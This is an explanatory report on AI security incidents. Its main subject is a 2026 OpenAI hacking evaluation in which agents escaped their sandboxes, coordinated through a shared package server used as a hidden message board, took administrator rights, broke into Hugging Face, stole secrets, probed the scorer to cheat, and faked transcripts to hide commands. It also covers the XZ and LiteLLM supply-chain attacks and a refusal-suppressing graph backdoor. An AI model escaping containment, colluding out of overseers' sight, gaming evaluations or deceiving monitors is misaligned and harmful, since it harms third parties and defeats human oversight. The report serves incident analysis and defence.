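The investigator can separate some of these possibilities by replaying the episode in a sealed environment that records every attempted connection. If the attempts stop when the downloaded packages are removed and resume when they are restored, the packages are the likely cause. If the attempts continue without any downloads, the investigator should look at the task text and the agent's own commands. A single replay with no connection attempts proves little, because the agent may act differently from one run to the next.

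## OpenAI's research network, May to September 2026

Alibaba's staff first took ROME's traffic for an ordinary security problem and only later traced it to an agent. OpenAI's responders investigated a suspicious network scan on 27 June 2026 and correctly traced it to AI agents, but let the agents continue. Two weeks later, agents in the same kind of test broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took credentials and private data. By then OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble three times.

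### The test and the package server

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents worked in sandboxes without several of the safeguards in the company's public products, because OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or each other, but they could install software packages from Artifactory, JFrog's package server, which OpenAI ran inside its research network.

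Many jobs shared this server and one set of login details, so agents could read any file that another agent left there. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note asking for a file that its task needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became what OpenAI calls a "message board". After the incident, OpenAI traced the first note to 12 May and the first stray file that agents wrote to the server to 20 April. It does not mention anyone noticing either event at the time.

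Some of the 898 tasks may be impossible. 198 of them (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board in July. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent, caused most of the harm. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, with reduced safeguards.

### What staff saw and decided

Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI has not named the team or said what the team concluded, whom it told or what it did next. The team may have thought that a wrong setting had allowed the access. Some jobs were allowed to browse the web through a controlled cache and others were not, so an observer had to know a job's rules to tell whether its access was allowed. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could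 have prevented the Hugging Face breach* claims that OpenAI knew in late May that models were exploiting a flaw to get out. OpenAI admits only that the team saw the access, and the team could have seen it without knowing how the agents had got it.

On the evening of 26 June (all times here are UTC), agents gained administrator rights on Artifactory and created two administrator accounts. The next day a security monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines to see which services respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI does not explain this advice or say whether anyone checked the server's list of accounts, which had included the two new ones since the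 previous evening.

The agents kept using the server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. A monitoring alert followed on 5 July. While restoring the service, responders found an unapproved account, changed settings and plug-ins that could run commands. They concluded that the server had been compromised at administrator level. They took it offline, preserved its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 on 6 July. They also removed the shared login from new jobs, closed the weakness that the agents had used and reported it to JFrog.

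Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July an agent reached the public internet again. The rebuild had wiped the message board, but agents set up a new one that afternoon, this time writing their messages in folder names.

OpenAI reports no further alert until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

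At 12:03 on 19 July the monitoring tool flagged unusual calls, made with Artifactory's permissions, to the systems that control access rights. Staff linked the calls to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the intervening five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created another administrator account.

Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts models had created and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. The responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to an attack on its own systems, and had also found the address of OpenAI's package server during its investigation. Willison highlights this detail in a timeline he built from OpenAI's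 talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

### Why correct findings did not add up

OpenAI says the message board's existence and importance were "not apparent" to the leaders of the July response. But one team had seen an agent use the board in May, and responders had described it accurately on 27 June, eight days before the leaders needed to know about it. OpenAI has not explained why this information did not reach them. If the on-call staff closed the June case as test activity, nobody searching for open security problems on 5 July would have found that case.

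| Date | What staff had in front of them | What they decided | What else was in OpenAI's records or known to other staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A port sweep from an evaluation whose agents used a message board | Let the run continue | Two new administrator accounts; the forbidden internet access of late May |
| 5 to 7 July | A package server under someone else's control | Repair it and resume the evaluations | The message board, which responders had found on 27 June |
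| 17 July | News that unknown agents had attacked Hugging Face | Ask whether OpenAI's data was safe | Agents had taken over a server in OpenAI's own network two weeks earlier |

Considered apart from the message board, the compromise of 5 July looked like a weakness in one product, which staff could fix. The board made any such weakness far more serious. Suppose 1,000 agents work separately and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. On average, one gets out. If that agent can post instructions where the others will read them, the other 999 can follow. Fixing the weakness solves only part of the problem if the agents still have a shared place to write, because they can share instructions for exploiting the next one just as quickly.

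The nature of the test also made the danger harder to recognise. Monitoring tools raise alerts for port sweeps, stolen logins and new administrator accounts because intruders produce them, but an agent trying hard at ExploitGym may produce them too. Once responders knew that the sweep came from ExploitGym, they had an explanation for the alert. However, the evaluation's rules allowed agents to attack only the target in their task, not to attack the package server or search the research network, so the alert was a true positive.

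A monitoring program can do part of this check automatically. The software that starts an evaluation assigns each agent a target, so the operator can give the list of assignments to the monitoring program and have it raise the severity of any scan or login attempt directed elsewhere. A sweep of the research network would fail this check even during a hacking test.

A permission check would have missed the message board, because agents were allowed to use the package server. To detect it, the operator would have to look at what agents did on the server. Agents installing software mainly download files, so files or folders on the server that match no known package are suspicious. Flagging these could have raised an alert as early as 20 April. The rule would need some tuning, because a package server also creates folders when it stores copies of what it fetches.

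The timing may also have contributed. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at a weekend, and the outage began on the US Independence Day holiday. OpenAI doesn't mention staffing, but at a weekend it is harder for an on-call engineer to find the colleague who saw something similar a month before.

### Which decision would have changed

OpenAI published two judgements of these signals on the same day. In its technical report, OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some of them "could have" triggered an earlier response. Its blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says "should have" instead, which comes closer to admitting a mistake. Neither document specifies which decision should have been different.

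In late May, the team that saw forbidden internet access had enough reason to open a security case. An agent had broken a network rule, which counts as an incident under the US definition given at the start, whatever the cause. The team could have opened a case without stopping the training, and doing so would have left the next responder a record of the message board. OpenAI hasn't published what the team did, so it may have opened one.

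The evidence on 27 June was strong enough to pause the run. Responders had already established that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages and using a shared server to move through the network. Pausing would have meant losing some computing time. The best argument for the on-call staff is that hacking evaluations probably set off many alerts, and a team that stops for each one will never finish a test. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff had closed before. But frequent harmless alerts are a reason to investigate quickly, and here the investigation was complete and had found a breach of the sandbox.

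Stopping that run might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from later runs and used a different weakness in the package server. The main benefit would have been giving staff time to inspect the server, where they could have found the unapproved administrators about eight days earlier.

OpenAI's decision to restart the evaluations on 7 July, two days after it discovered the compromise, had the most direct consequences. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the attack grew out of ExploitGym runs that OpenAI launched from that day on, so these agents would not have been running if the evaluations had stayed off. The leaders apparently did not know about the message board, but they did know that something in their research network had taken over a server and changed its settings.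 They had preserved the old server's storage, which presumably still held the messages. It would have been sensible for someone to read enough of that storage before the restart to explain what the agents had been doing for the previous week.

By 17 July it was too late to protect Hugging Face, but OpenAI could still have protected its own secrets. The two companies discussed only whether OpenAI's data was safe that day. If they had also compared technical traces, they might have found the connection three days earlier, provided Hugging Face had already noticed the address of OpenAI's server. Neither company has said whether Hugging Face had.

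The 19 July alert did not identify the cause on its own, but the accounts involved belonged to the package server that agents had taken over two weeks earlier. This gave staff grounds to suspend the accounts while they investigated, and they had two hours and 40 minutes to do so before the agents read the stored secrets.

### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company uses language models to separate real signals from the daily noise in its security telemetry, and that a correlation between several signals exposed the break-in.

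Correlation helps because weak signals rarely coincide by chance. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 machines and three kinds of low-level alert, and each kind goes off on 5% of the machines every day for harmless reasons. Staff receive 150 alerts a day, and most will get little attention. If the three kinds are unrelated, the chance that all of them go off on the same machine on one day is

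0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1 in 8,000

so with 1,000 machines this happens about once in eight days. A person can investigate that thoroughly. In practice, one harmless event such as a software update often sets off several kinds of alert at once, so the true number is higher. A language model may be able to help here, because it can read the update notice along with the alerts.

The system worked more slowly than the company's first statement suggests. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, reports that several layers of the defences produced signals, but the system did not raise their severity as it should have. As a result, nobody saw the full extent of the attack while it was in progress. SANS, a security training organisation, also notes that the early probes were low-confidence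 signals, each below the threshold for escalation. These reports are compatible with the company's first statement if the correlation that exposed the attack came late.

According to OpenAI, agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face production machine at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. Their last recorded action came about 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. Of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered, 44% fell on the Saturday. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this did not reliably happen before.

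Hugging Face still found the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI's agents had regained internet access on 8 July, but OpenAI raised no alert until the 19th. Hugging Face's task was easier in one respect, because it was not running a hacking test. Once its staff had put the signals together, they had no innocent explanation for them.

Hugging Face also used language models to reconstruct the attack from its full record, and says this took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused, because the records were full of real attack commands and the models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company.

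The analysis was difficult even with this help. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had encoded their traffic. SANS adds that the records contained agents' monologues and test code that resembled malicious software, which could mislead investigators.

Hugging Face has not published how many alerts its models dismiss, how many of those dismissals are wrong, or how often the models raise false alarms. The case therefore shows that automated triage can help find an intrusion, but not how reliably it does so. The company's business is hosting open models, so it also has an interest in recommending them to investigators.

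### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI invited two people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at the company and had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work and a copy of the message board. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits, and the investigators used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where they note it.

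Their work does not test OpenAI's account of the missed signals. The agreed period began on 26 June, after the events of May, and almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The agreed scope also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. The decisions of 27 June and 7 July are therefore known only from OpenAI's description. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, which might eventually make internal records public.

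The two accounts mostly agree on the events of July. OpenAI dates the first message after the rebuild to 16:01 on 8 July. The investigators say the main board started that evening and a smaller one about five hours earlier, which is consistent with OpenAI's time. They also give a much better idea of how much activity there was to detect. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, or nearly 600 an hour, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Similar activity had already brought down the old server on 4 July, so a limit on how much agents could write to the new one might have raised an alert within hours. Whether the activity would have stood out depends on the server's ordinary load, which OpenAI has not published.

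The accounts differ about why the agents attacked. OpenAI emphasises that they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Hugging Face, working from its own evidence, similarly believed that the intrusion was "an attempt to cheat the evaluation" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents wanted to cheat, but conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Many agents could already calculate the expected answer, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Monitoring teams therefore need to do more than guard the answers, because agents investigating the scoring software are also an early sign of cheating.

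A second difference concerns the reliability of the transcripts. Some agents found a way to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, all of them small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different log from the one the investigators received, or if OpenAI means only that agents could not hide how they set up the deception, which did remain visible in the transcripts. The investigators admit that they could have missed a more skilful case, partly because they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that often made mistakes.

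The agents showed little sign of falsifying their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. They often wrote openly about wanting to deceive the scorer.

### Changes to incident response

OpenAI's main new measure is to use software to monitor this reasoning in more settings. The company already monitored the chain of thought in many training runs and in most of its internal programming work, but not in the evaluations behind the attack. It now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

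That claim is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans, but it comes from a test on a known case. OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to find this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch a different one. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and in June the run continued even though responders received an alert and diagnosed the problem correctly.

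Under a new rule, responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. People have to order the pause, according to OpenAI's report, although CyberScoop's *OpenAI* describes it as automatic. OpenAI is working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody responds to a page.

On 27 June this rule would have favoured a pause if the alert counted as severe. The port sweep was real, so nobody could have called the alert a false positive. The rule will work only if staff reserve "false positive" for alerts about activity that didn't happen. A responder who marks an alert as false because "it's only the evaluation" would repeat the June decision under the new procedure.

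OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and they then have 30 minutes to decide. If these limits had applied to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, they would have led to a pause by 13:03 at the latest, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets. But OpenAI announced the limits for its chain-of-thought monitors, and it is not clear that they also cover alerts from conventional security tools, such as this one.

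OpenAI is also writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a severity level for each. The list will include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, so staff would have to escalate a message board even if the on-call engineer did not find it worrying. The plan also specifies which teams must take part and who may stop a run or approve a restart. This could have mattered on 7 July, although even someone with clear authority to approve a restart needs to know what other teams have found.

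OpenAI is also developing a tool that can halt every evaluation of a given type across the company. It is adding tripwires, such as false credentials that no legitimate job would use. SANS also recommends false credentials, because agents struggle to tell them from real ones. They are particularly useful during hacking tests, because an agent that uses one planted outside its assigned target can't be doing permitted work.

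The monitoring also needs protection. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of the security tool that raised that day's alert. OpenAI does not report that any agent used them to interfere with the sensors, but an intruder with such access might be able to suppress the next alert. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping the monitoring credentials on a separate system that no research job can reach, and by raising an alert whenever a sensor stops reporting.

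## Tampered software packages: XZ Utils and LiteLLM

The package server that OpenAI's agents took over held software written by outsiders. Most AI companies depend on such software, and an attacker who changes it at its source can reach many companies without breaking into any of them. Two such attacks were discovered because a computer was slow. In 2024 a developer investigated logins that took an extra half second and found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression programs that most Linux systems include. In March 2026 an engineer's laptop froze because of a malicious version of LiteLLM, a package that passes requests to language models from many providers.

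### How a changed package reaches a machine

Programmers publish Python packages on PyPI, the main public registry. A company's program lists the packages it needs and often the versions it accepts. An installer such as pip then usually installs the newest accepted version of each, along with any other packages those packages need. Companies often run the installer in an automated build, which bundles the program and everything it needs into an image and copies that image to the training or serving machines. A tampered package in the build therefore reaches every machine that runs the image.

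The rule "litellm==1.80.0" accepts only that version, whereas "litellm>=1.80" also accepts any newer version, including one an attacker has just uploaded. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, of which 2,054 (88%) had rules that allowed the malicious versions. Someone who installs one of these packages may not know that it also installs LiteLLM.

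System software such as XZ reaches servers more slowly. Linux distributions like Debian compile the project's source code and test the result in a development version of the distribution before most users get it. Servers then receive it with their ordinary updates.

### XZ Utils: an extra half second at login

In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) describes odd symptoms he saw over several weeks on Debian's development version. Logins through SSH, the standard program for controlling a server remotely, used a lot of processor time. Valgrind, a tool that checks programs for memory errors, also reported some. Both problems involved liblzma, the part of XZ that other programs load.

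Andres Freund timed SSH login attempts with a made-up user name. SSH refused the login after 0.299 seconds without the backdoored library and 0.807 seconds with it. The client program used the same amount of processor time in both cases, so the extra work was in the server program.

SSH does not use liblzma directly. Debian and several other distributions modify SSH to report to systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on Linux, and the library they use for this loads liblzma. When Freund started the SSH server by hand, the delay disappeared, because the hidden code ran only if the program's environment looked like that of a real server. The code could also detect some debugging tools. Once he knew the conditions, he could reproduce the delay without logging in, by requesting the server program's help text. This took about half a second when the code was active, compared with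 a hundredth of a second when it was inactive.

He then recorded the processor's path through the program with the code active and with it inactive, and looked for where the two recordings diverged. The slow step was a search through tables that list where each function is in memory. The code searched for a function that SSH uses to check a user's cryptographic key, and redirected calls to that function to itself. Freund had not worked out what the replacement checked for. Because it ran before the login was complete, he thought it probably let an attacker log in or run commands.

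At first he assumed that someone had compromised Debian's copy of the package, but the problem was in the XZ project's own releases, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Most of the malicious code was in the project's public repository, disguised as compressed test files that no test in 5.6.0 used. The line that activated the code was only in the release archives, so people who read the repository would not have seen that line.

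The hidden code had caused crashes and valgrind errors, and version 5.6.1 included workarounds for them. The person who had committed the code discussed these "fixes" on mailing lists as if they were ordinary repairs, which gave the errors a harmless explanation. Freund doesn't mention trying such an explanation himself. The mailing-list discussions were one reason he thought this person was probably involved and not just the victim of a break-in.

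Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the release of version 5.6.0 to late February and 5.6.1 to 9 March. Freund published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the first bad release. He had reported the problem to Debian's security team and then to other distributions, but not to the XZ project, because the project appeared to be involved. Few distributions had adopted the new versions, and those that had mostly included them in pre-release versions. His report describes no break-in that used the backdoor.

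### LiteLLM: a frozen laptop

The attackers apparently reached LiteLLM through the Trivy security scanner. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that TeamPCP, a criminal group, compromised Trivy on 19 March 2026. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, had replaced its credentials after an earlier breach, but not all at once, so the attackers could have used a still-valid old credential to steal the new ones.

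LiteLLM's automated build used Trivy to scan for vulnerabilities. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the team believes the attack started with Trivy and that the attackers then uploaded two versions of the package to PyPI, bypassing the official release process.

| Time on 24 March 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | Version 1.82.7 appears on PyPI |
| 10:52 | Version 1.82.8 appears |
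| 10:58 | A code editor on Callum McMahon's laptop installs 1.82.8 |
| 11:09 | McMahon forces the frozen laptop to restart |
| 11:40 | He finds the malicious file |
| 11:58 | He confirms that PyPI is still serving it and reports it |
| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines the package (calculated from PyPI's figures) |
| By 16:00 | LiteLLM and PyPI have deleted both versions |

FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* is an account by McMahon, a research scientist at the AI company. He had not asked for LiteLLM, but his editor started an old company tool that depended on it without limiting the version. The processor was at 100%, about 11,000 processes were running, and the editor requested network access just as the machine froze.

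FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces McMahon's conversation with Claude Code, which he asked to investigate. Claude first concluded that one of its own sessions had got stuck in a loop, because the processes were running short base64-encoded programs and Claude Code passes programs to Python in the same way. As evidence, it cited records from a different shutdown ten hours earlier. When McMahon said that the earlier shutdown was probably unrelated, Claude blamed an editor update for failing to close old processes. McMahon did not believe the first explanation and kept asking. A search of the installed packages for the encoded text then led to LiteLLM.

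Both explanations fitted most of the evidence, and they were reasonable because few people are ever the first to encounter new malware. But Claude had declared that the machine showed no signs of malicious activity before checking what the encoded programs did.

The malware was visible only because of a mistake in it. Version 1.82.8 contained a file that Python runs every time it starts. The file started a second copy of Python, which ran the file again and started a third, and so on until the laptop ran out of capacity and froze. Without this mistake, the malware could have collected passwords and cloud keys and sent them out with little visible effect. Version 1.82.7 lacked the file and ran its malicious code only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server, so it would not have frozen the laptop this way.

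A later stage of the malware was more dangerous for operators of many servers. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that on a cluster run by Kubernetes, a common system for managing servers, the malware tried to read all stored secrets and install a backdoor on every machine. It also reports that the owner's account closed the public discussion on GitHub as "not planned" while hundreds of bots filled it with spam. McMahon had also written to PyPI, which was important because reporting a suspected package only to its project can fail, as the attacker may control the project's accounts.

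### Exposure and known harm

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from the upload of the malicious LiteLLM versions to their quarantine, with the first report after 1 hour and 19 minutes. LiteLLM's update gives about 40 minutes of availability and *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46, but both figures are almost certainly too low. An upload at 10:39 would put the first report at 11:58, exactly when McMahon wrote to PyPI after downloading the malicious version again. An operator who searched installation logs only up to 11:25, the quarantine time in FutureSearch's analysis, would miss more than an hour and a half of possible infections. LiteLLM advises users to check installations up to 16:00.

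PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the two versions, but one automated build can download a package many times, so this figure doesn't measure the number of victims. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports an estimate by the security company CloudSEK that 2,500 organisations and over 430,000 automated pipelines were exposed. CloudSEK calls these figures reconstructed exposure and says they need independent verification.

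Mercor, which provides training data to AI companies, said it had suffered a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). According to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, the company said it was one of thousands of firms affected by the LiteLLM compromise. The malware was built to steal credentials, and neither PyPI nor LiteLLM reports that anyone used it to alter a model. Attackers could still use stolen credentials to access weights or training code later, so affected operators had to replace their credentials.

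### A small fault or a designed control

On 27 March, attackers published two malicious versions of Telnyx, a PyPI package for telephone and messaging services. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links this third case to the same campaign. PyPI handled it differently, with an automatic quarantine triggered by reports from a group of trusted security researchers, whose reports it gives extra weight.

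| Case | First public sign of trouble | First explanation | How it came to light | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 | Slow logins, heavy processor use, valgrind errors | A compromise of Debian's own package | A developer investigating a small fault | About five weeks before disclosure |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | A frozen laptop | A runaway Claude Code session | An engineer investigating the freeze | 2 h 32 min before quarantine |
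| Telnyx 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 | Reports to PyPI | Not published | Trusted reporters and automatic quarantine | 3 h 42 min before quarantine |

The automatic system quarantined Telnyx nearly two hours after the first report. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM faster, 1 hour and 12 minutes after the first of 13 reports. LiteLLM is a very popular package and its malware crashed a machine, which probably brought in reports faster. Two cases are too few to compare the methods, but unlike the discovery of the LiteLLM malware, the Telnyx quarantine did not depend on a mistake by the attacker.

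PyPI also recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore recent releases. A three-day delay would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM versions and both Telnyx versions. It would not have kept out XZ, which went undetected for about five weeks. A cooldown works only if somebody else installs the new version first and notices the problem. It can also delay urgent security fixes, so operators need a way to let those through.

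### What each check proves

Four checks can establish where software came from or whether it has changed.

| Check | What a pass proves | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one used for the reference hash | A file that was already malicious when someone recorded the hash |
| Signature | Someone with the secret key signed this exact file | A malicious release signed by the real maintainer or by a thief |
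| Provenance record | A particular build process made the file from a particular source | Malicious source code, or a malicious release that a thief approved |
| Hardware attestation | The machine loaded software with particular hashes | Approved software that is malicious, or a later change in memory |

LiteLLM 1.82.8 would have passed a simple hash check. A Python package contains a list of its files and their hashes, and because the attackers built the package in the normal way, the list included the malicious file with its correct hash.

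The reference hash is useful only if it comes from a version that the operator already trusts. A lock file records the exact version and hash of every package at one time, and the installer then refuses anything else. A list of version numbers gives less protection, because one release can contain several files and PyPI used to accept new files for old releases. An attacker with stolen credentials could have added a malicious file to a version that people had used safely for years. In July 2026, Willison quoted an announcement that PyPI now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days. PyPI knew of no attack that had exploited the earlier policy.

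A package signature works like the prompt signatures described earlier. Anyone can check it with the public key that matches the publisher's secret key:

Verify(public key, file, signature) = true or false

The check does not test what the file does. In *Re*, a reply to Freund on the same mailing list, Anthony Liguori (2024) observed that the XZ attacker clearly had access to the project's signing key. A bad release could therefore carry a genuine signature. Liguori also distrusted the older releases on the project's website, since the attacker could have altered and re-signed them.

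The user also needs the right public key. LiteLLM has signed its Docker images (the ready-made bundles described above) since version 1.83.0. It recommends fetching the key from a specific entry in its code history, which nobody can alter without changing the entry's hash. If users fetched the key from the same place as the image, an attacker who controlled that place could replace both.

A provenance record is a signed statement of which source code and build process produced a file. PyPI supports these records through its Trusted Publishers scheme, in which a project names the build process that may publish its packages. That process receives a short-lived credential, so a thief has little time to use it. The malicious LiteLLM versions published in March had no matching release in the project's GitHub repository. Software that required a provenance record could have rejected them automatically.

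FutureSearch claims that Trusted Publishers would have prevented the attack. This is plausible for the upload as it happened, provided that LiteLLM had also revoked its long-lived credentials. But the compromised scanner was part of LiteLLM's automated build. If the scanner had had access to the publishing step, the attackers might have published from there, with a genuine provenance record. LiteLLM's new build system isolates its steps from each other, which should make this harder.

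Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) reports a second attack on LiteLLM on 21 October 2026, in which version 1.107.0 contained malware that stole cloud and AI credentials. The attackers also compromised the official Docker images, which had been safe in March. LiteLLM had by then adopted Trusted Publishers and image signing. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen GitHub login tokens both to push the malicious packages and to approve them. If these approvals passed through the official release process, the malicious version could have had a valid signature and an accurate provenance record. A second approval helps only if the attacker can neither steal both approvers' credentials nor use one person's credentials for both steps.

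Provenance would have made the XZ attack harder to hide. If distributions had accepted only archives that an automatic process built from the public repository, the attacker would have had to put the activating line in the repository, where other programmers might have noticed it. They might also have missed it, since apparently nobody had noticed the disguised test files that were already there.

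Hardware attestation checks what a particular machine has loaded. As the machine starts, each program hashes the next one before running it, and a security chip chains the hashes together, much as in the change log described for Grok's prompts:

mₙ = H(mₙ₋₁, H(componentₙ))

Here m is the value the chip stores. The final m changes if any component changes or the components load in a different order. The operator sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs the number together with m, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number stops an intruder from replaying an old signed response. The operator then compares m with the value expected for the approved software. If the approved software includes a backdoored copy of XZ, the values match and the check doesn't detect the backdoor.

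### Changes that these checks miss

Besides its weights, a model has a computation graph, which lists the operations that the software performs with the weights, and their order. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) added a backdoor to the graphs of two small models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B, without changing the learned weights. When a secret phrase appeared in the prompt, the extra operations suppressed the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 62% of harmful test prompts for Phi-3 and 70% for Llama, compared with 0% before.

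A checksum of the weights alone would still match. The change slowed responses by only about 5 milliseconds, or 1.2%, which is about a hundredth of the delay that Freund noticed, and ordinary variation between requests could easily hide it. Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing or signing the complete graph along with the weights, so that any added operation changes the hash or invalidates the signature. An operator should also include the tokenizer and the settings, since these affect the answers.

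File checks also miss changes in memory, such as the edited system prompt described at the start. The malicious library in the XZ backdoor altered the running SSH server without changing the server's file. A hash of that file would have matched, and so would a hash of the library if the operator had taken the reference from the official release. Zhang and colleagues list tampering with the running environment separately from a compromised model store or update system because each needs its own monitoring.

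The weights should not change while a model is serving, so an operator can rehash them in memory at intervals. A model with 70 billion two-byte weights occupies 140 gigabytes, which takes 70 seconds to hash at 2 gigabytes a second. The operator could therefore run the check every hour but not before every answer. The hashing program needs protection too, because an intruder with full control of the machine could make it report the old hash. Tests of the model's outputs avoid this problem because they need no access to the machine.

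### Model signing in 2026

It is uncertain how many developers sign their models in 2026. LiteLLM signs its software images, but signing a program does not protect the model it serves. Schulz and colleagues reported in 2025 that ONNX, a widely used model file format, had no built-in integrity check for changes to a model's computational graph. They proposed a public registry of hashes for trusted releases so that operators could check their copies against it.

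An operator who receives an unsigned model can still hash all its files on arrival and check them against those hashes before every load. This detects later changes. To detect tampering that happened before the model arrived, the operator needs reference hashes from the developer, preferably sent through a separate channel from the download.

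## Tests of whether a served model has changed

An operator can hash a model's files, but its customers see only the answers the API returns. Sending the same question every day and looking for a different answer raises constant false alarms, because a model can answer the same question differently even when nobody has changed its weights, prompt or settings.

### Why the same weights give different answers

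Some of the variation is intentional, because the serving software normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. It derives these from logits, the scores the model calculates for every token in its vocabulary. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the token with the highest score, so in theory the answer never varies.

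In practice, an unchanged model's calculations can vary slightly for the same input, because rounding makes the last digits depend on the order in which the chips add numbers. Servers process requests from many customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order, so the calculation for one customer depends slightly on how busy the server is. A different type of GPU or a new version of its software has a similar effect. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network, vary more because a tiny difference can send a token to a different part.

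A change in the last digits usually has no visible effect. But if two tokens have almost the same score, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model, given the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different answers. Engineers can remove much of this variation by keeping the order of operations the same for every batch size, but this works only while the hardware and software stay the same, and some providers use mixed hardware. Anthropic, for example, serves Claude on three kinds of chip.

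A useful test therefore has to allow for this normal variation.

### Comparing two samples of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two samples of answers to the same prompts. One sample comes from the API, and the other from a reference, such as a copy of the published weights that the tester runs. If both are the same model, an API answer should resemble a reference answer as closely as two reference answers resemble each other. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures how far this is from being true:

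MMD = average k(r, r′) + average k(a, a′) − 2 × average k(r, a)

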